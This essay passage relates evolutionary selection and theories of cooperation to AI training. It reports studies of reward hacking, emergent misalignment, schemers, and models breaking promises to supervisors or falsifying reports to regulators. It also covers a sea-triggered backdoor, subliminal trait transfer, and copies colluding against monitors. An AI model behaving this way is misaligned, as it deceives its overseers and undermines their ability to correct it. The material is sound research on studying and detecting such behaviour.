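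*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a simpler procedure called RandOpt. It makes random changes to a pretrained model's weights, checks which of the altered models perform well, and combines their predictions. Random guessing would be hopeless in a network with random weights, but models that are good at one task or another are common near pretrained weights. Much of the useful variation is already near the pretrained model, just as some foxes from Canadian fur farms were already friendly.

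Selection can also act on instances, the running copies of a model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a customer who hands the next job to the instance that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. This changes behaviour over time only if the instances differ in something that lasts, such as their memories or instructions. Otherwise, the survivors will behave just as the whole group did. The behaviour favoured also depends on who or what is judging. A customer may object to a job done dishonestly, but an automatic scorer that checks only whether the job is finished will reward it.

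The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, comes even closer to natural selection because it keeps branching lineages of parents and descendants. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) notes that the developers specify a weight that helps determine which agents become parents. A language model also writes the changes, so the variation isn't blind.

All of these methods still involve a developer. But they weaken any argument that AI can't evolve because gradient descent isn't evolution, since developers can use random variation whenever they choose.

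### Traits that nobody rewarded

Darwin warned that a breeder who selects for one trait will almost certainly change others by accident. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in AI "trait hitchhiking". Training makes a trait more or less common, even though the reward doesn't target it, because the trait tends to appear in outputs that score well or badly.

They first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A separate trait had no effect on the reward, but the researchers could make it more common among the good actions or the bad ones. The trait rose when it was more common among the good actions and fell when it was more common among the bad ones, and the Price equation reproduced the curves.

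Their main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. In five training conditions, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four answers, and this hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A sixth condition had no hints. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the hint. Each condition had three runs of 1,600 questions, with eight answers to each question.

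The researchers then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up almost unaffected. In the other conditions, some models followed nearly every wrong hint:

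| Training hints correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model could learn the arithmetic, since it answered 99% of the test questions correctly when trained without hints. When trained with hints that were right 90% of the time, it could score 90% by copying them, and a developer who looked only at the score might have thought it was learning to multiply. Hint-following is a slightly odd example of a hitchhiker, and closer to a shortcut, because it earned much of the reward itself. An AI trained with mostly honest partners might similarly learn to believe whatever partners tell it, and score well until a partner lied.

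Runs with the same model, reward and hint accuracy also produced different results. At 90% accuracy, two runs produced followers and one didn't. Three runs per condition are too few to estimate the odds precisely, but the result supports Soares's suspicion that similar incentives can lead to different dispositions. It also gives developers a reason to train a model more than once before concluding that a method produces cooperation.

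Averaged over the runs, the change that the Price equation gave for each condition was within 0.016 of the change the researchers measured directly. The fit is close because the equation is true by definition, and any gap comes from estimating probabilities with a limited sample of answers. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened, and they don't claim that it forecasts a training run. Developers can use it to detect that a trait is spreading in time to stop it, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but they have to think of the trait first in order to measure it.

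A further experiment followed 15 features of a model's internal activity during 20 training steps on arithmetic word problems. Features that had gone with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that had gone with wrong answers became less active. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To get this result, the researchers froze the layers up to the point where they measured the features, so that the same text always produced the same reading and the transmission term was zero. In ordinary training those layers also change, so a pattern that once represented concern for a customer might come to represent something else, and the fixed measurement would miss the change. Values are presumably somewhere inside the network, so the transmission term, which this experiment removed, may matter most for telling whether a model cares about anyone.

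### Why varied training favours general motives

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) examines which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments they have so far made mostly in words. The framework predicts that using the same amount of computing power on more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

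Suppose a developer has 10,000 training problems. If they all come from one card game, training can strengthen the habit of leading with the highest card 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly across 100 games, training can strengthen a habit that helps in only one game just 100 times. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every game, so training can still strengthen that habit 10,000 times.

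The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Making it ten times rarer at the start can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. A commenter pointed out that this works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others. The commenter added that reasoning about reward might also spread because it improves quickly with practice, even if it works badly at first.

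The argument applies to any general strategy, including keeping agreements. Human ancestors needed other people for hunting, childcare and defence, so a disposition to treat partners well helped them in most of what they did. A language model may spend much of its training on programming and mathematics problems, all of which have a grader but few of which involve a partner. If only 5 of the 100 games involve a partner, training has 500 chances to reinforce keeping agreements and 10,000 to reinforce working out what the grader rewards. More variety would help cooperation only if the added environments contained others whom the model benefited from treating well.

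### What a successor inherits

A child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If an unusual combination of genes made one parent exceptionally patient, the child will probably get only some of them. The parent also has to teach the child anything the parent has learned. Copying a model preserves all of its weights, and so everything it learned in training. If a model has learned to deal fairly with difficult customers, a million copies can do so immediately.

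Exact copying does not help improve a trait, because selection requires differences between copies. It also spreads faults, because if a model's weights give it a treacherous disposition, every copy has that disposition too, whereas a treacherous person can harm only a limited number of people in one lifetime.

A new model may learn from text that earlier models wrote instead of starting from their weights. This is more like teaching than genetic inheritance, but it can pass on a trait without anyone noticing. Qureshi describes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans and others in which a model taught to prefer owls wrote apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. Training another model on those numbers could pass on the preference, which a human parent could not do by reading numbers to a child. A developer might therefore remove every unkind sentence from an earlier model's outputs and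 still pass on some of its unkindness.

A trait can also stay hidden within one model. In another experiment that Qureshi describes, researchers trained a model on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with food. Animal breeders have a similar problem with recessive genes, which healthy animals can carry for generations and which cause disease only when a pup inherits two copies. Breeders can now find many of these genes with a DNA test. Developers can read all of a model's weights, but they can't yet reliably tell from them what will trigger bad behaviour.

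## Whether training cooperation directly works better than evolving it

Natural selection could favour foragers' habit of sharing meat only if people who shared ended up with more surviving children. Droughts, infections and luck affected that number far more than any one meal did. An AI developer can score a generous act directly, seconds after a model performs it, and can do so millions of times. For example, a grader can mark a negotiating model down for hiding a defect from a buyer, even if hiding it would have made money. Animal breeders can also select for behaviour directly, but they have to wait a generation between rounds of selection.

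However, a grader can score only what it sees, so rewarding fair answers may produce a model that seeks reward instead of one that values fairness. Both kinds of model get the same ratings as long as the grader judges correctly.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote conversations that called for a particular trait in a particular field. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP tour in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most are working.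 The grading criteria favour updating only a few robots that are charging, with a way to undo the change.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received only ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. They compared the models on 53 independently built evaluations covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, safety and health. In another run, they used only health conversations for the 5% and tested the model on other subjects.

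| Training | Evaluations improved | Average gain (points) | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 44 of 53 | 9.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Health only, tested on other subjects | 17 of 19 | 11.3 | 14 | 1 |

More surprisingly, adding training about health alone raised the score for not cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly from 0.136 to 0.400. A control run showed that the rewards mattered more than the subject matter. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations from all the fields improved none significantly.

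A model can also look better behaved by refusing to answer. The trained model refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of cases compared with 13.2% on the alignment evaluations, and in 2.7% compared with 1.5% of everyday chats. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt to act as a careless medical adviser cut the baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.336. After the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had had no earlier reinforcement learning. The second comparison is weaker because ordinary reinforcement learning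 might have had the same protective effect.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an open replication, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The method therefore works outside OpenAI, though perhaps not on every model.

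These results don't show why the trained model behaves better. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned that graders in many settings reward honesty. All 53 evaluations have graders too, so a model that had learned only what graders reward could still do well on them. Sixteen of the evaluations used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of the difference could arise because models behave best when they recognise a test, or because the two groups of evaluations measure different things.

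### When training rewards cheating

Bad behaviour can also spread from one field to another. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

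In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but did not start behaving badly in general. In the main experiment, then, the model had apparently learned something closer to the character of an assistant who would secretly harm a user than a habit of writing insecure code. If so, the effect of rewarding a cooperative act could depend on what the act implies about whoever performs it. A model may learn less about kindness from sharing information because a contract requires it than from sharing it voluntarily.

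Betley's team gave the model bad answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning can produce similar results when a model finds the bad behaviour itself. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models factual documents about ways of cheating on tasks, then trained them on tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including trying to sabotage safety research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports some misalignment in a version with open models.

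Developers can reduce the spread by telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to misbehave later when nobody has given it permission. People make the same distinction when they bluff at poker but stay honest with their friends. The precaution is useful, but developers have to know which tasks can be cheated on, or else give permission more widely than they would like.

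These findings led Jagadeesh's team to look for the same effect in the opposite direction. The two sets of results are consistent. Direct training can change a model's behaviour far beyond the situations it covers, so the harm from a mistaken reward can spread as widely as the benefit from a good one.

### Testing whom a model is trying to please

Researchers can test whether a model cares about cooperating or about satisfying its grader by changing what it believes the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

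The researchers trained the models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Their simplest tests concerned programming style. Programmers in the language Python can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. One copy of a model learned that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and another copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, defines the result as:

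grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions, and *r*₂ is how often the second copy does. If *r*₁ is 70% and *r*₂ is 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The comparison needs two copies because documents about comprehensions might make any model use more of them, regardless of who the documents say likes them.

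The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during o3's training. The models' preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation changed much less, so reinforcement learning had not just made the models more obedient to authority in general.

Another test is closer to human cooperation. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

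| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The two columns together show that the later model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. From the figures for a grader that rewards honesty alone, you could conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy, since it broke 24% of its promises early on and only 9% later. But before the later model read any of the invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

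To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for rewards. Its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

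Cheating for rewards (often called reward hacking) is different from reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an AI steering a boat in a video game. It cheated by spinning in circles and collecting points, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of a reward model. Another model might notice that it could cheat on a coding test, expect the grader to catch it, and solve the problem properly. This model would be seeking reward without cheating, and it would get full marks in training.

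The o3 results come from one training run, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to replicate the results with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, since o3 probably had much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 and may have been better able to reason about its graders.

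The same method could help show what OpenAI's beneficial-trait training achieved. Researchers could teach one copy of the trained model that graders now reward honesty and another that they reward winning by any means. If both copies kept their promises equally often, that would be good evidence that the training had produced more than a tendency to do whatever graders reward.

### Different motives with the same reward

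Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research have a general explanation for why training leaves this uncertain, called the behavioural selection model. It treats a model's decisions as the result of many patterns of computation, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads to reward. Predicting whether a motive will spread means working out what a model with that motive would do and whether that would increase the motive's influence on later behaviour.

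Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that reviews the work. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which mistakenly requires a wrong answer, and the reviewer gives up to five points. An agent that wants to do what the user asked passes nine tests and gets four points from the reviewer, for a total of 13. An agent that wants reward also passes the mistaken test by writing a special case for it, and gets all five of the reviewer's points by adding comments that raise its score, for a total of 15.

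Two other kinds of agent could earn 15. One, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, has some long-term aim of its own and wants developers to deploy it so that it can pursue that aim. The other has no overall aim but has picked up separate desires to pass tests and to impress reviewers.

| What the agent wants | Reward with a mistaken test | Likely behaviour when nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
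| What the user asked for | 13 | Much the same |
| High reward | 15 | Uncertain; it may act as if a grader were present |
| A long-term aim of its own | 15 | Seeks power when it can do so safely |
| Passed tests and pleased reviewers | 15 | Depends on which desires the situation triggers |

Training favours all three unintended motives over the intended one, which is wanting what the user wants. If the developer corrects the test and finds a reviewer that judges accurately, all four agents can earn 15. The intended motive is then no longer at a disadvantage, but training still doesn't favour it over the others. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards.

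Other influences then determine which motive the model learns. Pretraining on human text may make the intended motive easy to find, and a model may never try the cheat that would have earned more reward. A single motive that works everywhere may be simpler to represent than many separate ones, and the pressures that Trait Selection Decomposition measures may favour it when training is varied. But acting on separate habits is quicker than reasoning about the grader each time. The behavioural selection model leaves out the effects of reflection, such as an AI thinking about its motives and deciding to change them.

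Human evolution had the same ambiguity, since a forager who felt sympathy and one who only calculated the return on each favour might have shared the same meat with the same people. Robert Frank argues that feelings prevailed partly because they were faster than calculation. But a model that can reason at length before every answer has less need for a fast substitute for reasoning.

Removing the models that fail a test can make the remaining uncertainty worse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines fitness-seekers as AIs that want reward or something else closely tied to the survival of their own motives, such as being deployed. Developers can look for them with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum if it believes the offer.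 An AI that wants to influence future models would decline, because accepting might stop developers from deploying it.

A developer who kept retraining until no model took the offer might therefore end up with the kind of model that is harder to detect, or with one that had learned to distrust the test. A cautious developer could keep some tests out of training and accept the results even when they are bad. But if every new model failed, the developer would have to deploy a model it knew to be misaligned, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

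### Letting cooperation emerge between agents

Developers could also put AI systems in a game together and let them discover that they do better by cooperating. This is closer to how human cooperation evolved. No grader has to judge whether an act was fair, because an agent that cheats its partners loses their help. If the only reward is the outcome of the game, agents also gain nothing by flattering a grader.

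What the agents learn depends on their partners. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier and an average of 20 rounds. Some partners retaliate, by cooperating until the learner defects and defecting from then on, and others do the same thing every time. The learner could adopt the retaliating strategy itself or always defect, and would earn these average totals:

| Partner | Learner retaliates | Learner always defects |
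|---|---|---|
| Retaliates | 80 | 44 |
| Always defects | 38 | 40 |
| Always cooperates | 80 | 120 |

If the partners are a mix of retaliators and defectors, the cooperative strategy earns more once about one partner in 19 retaliates. If they are a mix of retaliators and partners who always cooperate, training will teach the learner to exploit everyone unless more than half retaliate. A cleverer learner would do better by cooperating with partners who retaliate and exploiting those who don't. A grader that scored each act directly could penalise that exploitation even when the victim never complained.

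Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tried to evolve cooperation among language model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the experimenters paired them at random and let one agent in each pair give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount. The donor could see how its partner had recently treated others. At the end of each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents wrote strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies, and the game began again.

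All the agents would become richer if everyone gave generously, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing, unless others later refuse to help it. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When the experimenters let agents spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did even better, but the other two models didn't benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

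The rules and rewards were the same for all three models, so the differences must have come from the models themselves. Selection changed only the written strategies, not the weights, and it built on dispositions that earlier training had produced. The experiment is therefore a poor substitute for evolving cooperation from nothing. It suggests that evolving cooperation works best after training has given a model good dispositions.

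On present evidence, direct training is the better way to get cooperative behaviour towards people. It can reward a model for treating someone well even when that person cannot retaliate, and OpenAI's results show that the behaviour can carry over to other subjects. Games between agents are more useful for testing how a trained model behaves when it can gain by cheating. Neither method has yet produced a model shown to value cooperation for its own sake, and learning to cooperate with one another does not teach agents to care about humans.

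Developers sometimes don't want AI systems to cooperate, such as when they use one copy of a model to watch another and report misconduct. Redwood Research expects that a model interested only in its own reward would probably report its copy, since it would gain nothing by keeping quiet and might lose reward if developers found out. A model that had learned loyalty to its copies might protect them instead.

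## Whether cooperative feelings need minds that are only partly readable

A model that cares about its partners may behave exactly like one that only calculates, so a grader who sees only the behaviour cannot tell them apart. People have the same trouble with one another, but they can also watch faces and listen to voices. Robert Frank's theory depends on such cues. He argues that guilt and anger bind people to acts that go against their immediate interests, and that people benefit from having these feelings only if others can detect them.

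### Guilt, anger and the second shop

A shopkeeper might want to open a second shop in a town where she couldn't supervise the manager. A manager who cared only about money would steal from the till, so she would open the shop only if she could find someone too conscientious to steal. An applicant's capacity for guilt can therefore earn him a good salary if she can see it. Otherwise, it only stops him from stealing. Frank treats such cases as a kind of market failure, in which people lose good deals because they can't commit to conduct that will later look unattractive.

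Anger makes threats believable, much as guilt makes promises believable. Taking revenge on a cheat is often a waste of effort, but few people cheat someone who is known to lose their temper. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole pot. Before making an offer, the proposer read the other player's demand and saw a short video of her, though she was actually an actress. When she demanded at least 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, which most people would believe anyway, her expression made no difference. Anger therefore made a doubtful threat more believable, but the actress was angry on request, so the experiment is poor evidence that anger is hard to fake.

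### The cost of reading a partner

Frank's book gives an example using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier: 4 each if both players cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. If everyone could see who the cooperators were, cooperators would deal with one another and earn 4, leaving defectors to deal with each other and earn 2. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* describes imaginary defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads, who would soon die out. If nobody could tell cooperators from defectors, pairing would be random and cooperators would die out.

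Now suppose that anyone can read a partner correctly, but that the time and effort this takes reduce the payoff by 1. A cooperator who checks finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. A cooperator who doesn't check earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators. Checking is worthwhile only while *h* is below 75%. Below that share, cooperators check, so defectors can deal only with one another, earn 2 and become rarer. Above it, cooperators stop checking and defectors become more common. The share of cooperators therefore stays near 75%, which would explain why a mostly honest society still has some cheats.

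If checking costs *c*, the share of cooperators settles at (4 − *c*)/4:

| Cost of checking | Share of cooperators | Earnings of a cooperator who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| More than 2 | 0% | Less than 2 |

Cooperation collapses abruptly as reading gets harder. More than half the population still cooperates when checking costs 1.9, but cooperation collapses once the cost passes 2, because cooperators who check then earn less than defectors earn from one another.

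### Faking the signs

The example assumes that defectors can't imitate cooperators. Biologists call such imitation the green-beard problem, after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would receive help and give none, so it would spread. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) points out that a fitness penalty for faking isn't enough to prevent it, because selection would favour any mutation that reduced the penalty.

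A defender of Frank can answer that the same feeling causes both the blush and the honest act, so nobody can lose the honesty and keep the blush. This is plausible for blushing, which hardly anyone can control, but less so for smiling. Collins doubts that faking is very difficult, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail because people eventually find them out, in which case reputation matters more than any visible feeling.

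Language models make the problem worse. A model learns to write "I'm so sorry" from text by people who were sorry, and it can produce the words whether or not anything inside it would prevent a second offence. A defence of Frank's view requires the apology and the later behaviour to have a common cause, and training on text does not guarantee one.

### How well people read each other

People can also misjudge each other's character. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He thought it rational for translucent people to become "constrained maximisers", who pursue their own interests but keep a fair bargain with anyone they expect to keep it too.

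Whether this pays depends on how often they make mistakes. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools one of them. In all other cases both players defect and earn 2. With Frank's payoffs, the average earnings are:

- constrained maximiser: 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*
- cheat: 2 + 4*rq*

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*, where *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, *q* is the chance that a cheat fools a constrained maximiser, and *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If they make up half the population, *p* must be more than three times *q*. Even if they make up nearly all of it, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

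In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can read each other. They put 99 students who had not met into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Each then played against the other two and predicted what they would do. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, half of those above. The students predicted better than chance, although anyone planning to defect had good reason to hide it.

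*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and pools them with the original and two other replications, for a total of 702 participants. One of the three new studies found no ability to predict whether a partner would cooperate. Across all six studies, the odds that a player expected cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was going to cooperate as when the partner was not (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

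An effect of that size is real but small. Suppose players expect cooperation from 70% of people about to defect. An odds ratio of 2.19 then means they expect it from about 84% of people about to cooperate. Two cooperators both trust each other about 70% of the time (0.84 × 0.84), which is no more often than a cooperator trusts a defector. The ratio *p*/*q* is therefore about one, and Gauthier's argument requires it to be more than two.

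Experiments that looked at earnings point the same way. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that players predicted one another better than chance, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. This is a serious objection by Frank's own standard. Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, says economists may add unselfish tastes to their models only if they can plausibly show that such tastes don't hamper people in competition for resources. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* even reports that, to the researchers' surprise, players rejected partners who intended to cooperate more often than those who intended to defect.

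Manson and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments partly measured how well people judge whether a promise is sincere, which may be easier than judging character. Players who know about the game can promise to cooperate, so Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. The students cooperated in two-thirds of their decisions, but they could not tell when a partner would cooperate. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play, did not predict the students' decisions. People who watched a video of the conversation, also without knowing about the game, came close to beating chance, but they were reliably accurate only about the opposite sex.

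All of these experiments used near-strangers. Human ancestors mostly dealt with people they had known for years, so they could have read one another much better than students can after half an hour. They would also have remembered who had cheated whom, and it is hard to say how much more they learned from visible feelings.

### An objection to the game itself

In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that Frank's theory needs new foundations. They interpret him as relying on Gauthier's constrained maximisers, and they accept the game theorist Ken Binmore's criticism that these make no mathematical sense. In game theory the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so a player who would rather not cheat is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

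Suppose guilt lowers the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner from 6 to 3. Cooperating would bring 4, so each player prefers to cooperate if the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player needs only assurance that the other will cooperate. Ross and Dumouchel think emotions can provide it. They regard emotions as public signals whose meanings come from culture, not as private states, so on their view people use anger and guilt to settle which game they are playing. An AI that had learned these conventions from human writing might then be able to use them properly, whatever was going on inside it.

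The criticism is sound for perfectly rational players choosing how to act. It is weaker against Frank's account of how guilt evolved, because natural selection depends on how many offspring people leave rather than on how they feel. Two people can be in a prisoner's dilemma when payoffs are measured in offspring, but in an assurance game when their feelings are the payoffs. Whether such feelings evolve then depends on whether people who have them leave more offspring.

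### When nobody can see what others want

Economists have studied that question with models in which preferences determine what people do and material payoffs determine whose preferences spread. In 2001 Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, and separately Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, modeled large populations whose members meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences. Both pairs found that evolution leads people to behave as if they cared only about their own material payoffs.

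When kindness is hidden, partners cannot treat kind players differently from selfish ones. Both types meet the same mix of partners, so the selfish player always earns 2 more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. This applies only when kindness lowers a player's own payoff. When two partners meet repeatedly and cheating would end the relationship, kind and selfish players may both cooperate, and selection then favors neither.

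Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found an important exception in 2013. A partly moral preference can spread even though nobody can see it, if people tend to meet their own type. Their moral agent gives a weight *κ* to the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, and 1 − *κ* to the payoff she actually gets. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 4 to her, and defecting is worth 6(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ*, or 6 − 4*κ*. She cooperates if *κ* is above one half, which is also the threshold Hamilton's rule gives for relatedness with these payoffs. Evolution favours a *κ* equal to the degree to which people meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

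Copies of one AI model that mostly deal with one another satisfy this condition, but humans do not benefit, because a human is never the same type as the AI. The preference also differs from sympathy, because Alger and Weibull's agent considers what would happen if everyone did as she does, and she may have no particular concern for the person in front of her.

### When others catch a glimpse

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's 2007 paper *Evolution of Preferences* models players who see one another's preferences always, never or some of the time. If players always see them, an outcome can be stable only if it gives the population the highest average payoff available. Mutual defection fails this test. A few newcomers could cooperate when they recognise each other and defect against everyone else. They would earn 4 together and 2 with others, while everyone else would always earn 2, so the newcomers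 would spread.

Even occasional recognition can be enough to destabilise mutual defection. If the newcomers recognise each other in only one meeting out of a hundred and defect in the other 99, they still do slightly better than the defectors. This is consistent with Gauthier's demanding ratio because the newcomers are never fooled, so *q* is zero and any positive *p* is enough. Cooperators can manage even if they rarely read each other's minds, as long as cheats can't fake the signs they rely on.

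In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, players see an opponent's preferences either perfectly or not at all. In Ely and Szentes's more pessimistic model of self-reproducing machines, buyers get a slightly blurred view and can miss small deviations. For AI, then, the kind of mistakes inspectors make matters as well as the number. An inspection that reliably catches large betrayals could still miss a slow drift towards selfishness.

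### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be completely transparent to each other, and then they can cooperate without any feelings. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit this one:

1. Read the other program.
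2. Compare it with this program, character by character.
3. If the two are identical, cooperate.
4. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each earns 4. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the comparison in step 2 fails, the other program defects, and the player who switched earns 2. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players will never meet again and neither program cares about anything.

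The program is fragile because an extra space in one copy makes both defect. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

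Two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and the two programs cooperate when they find that proof. The method works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different ways.

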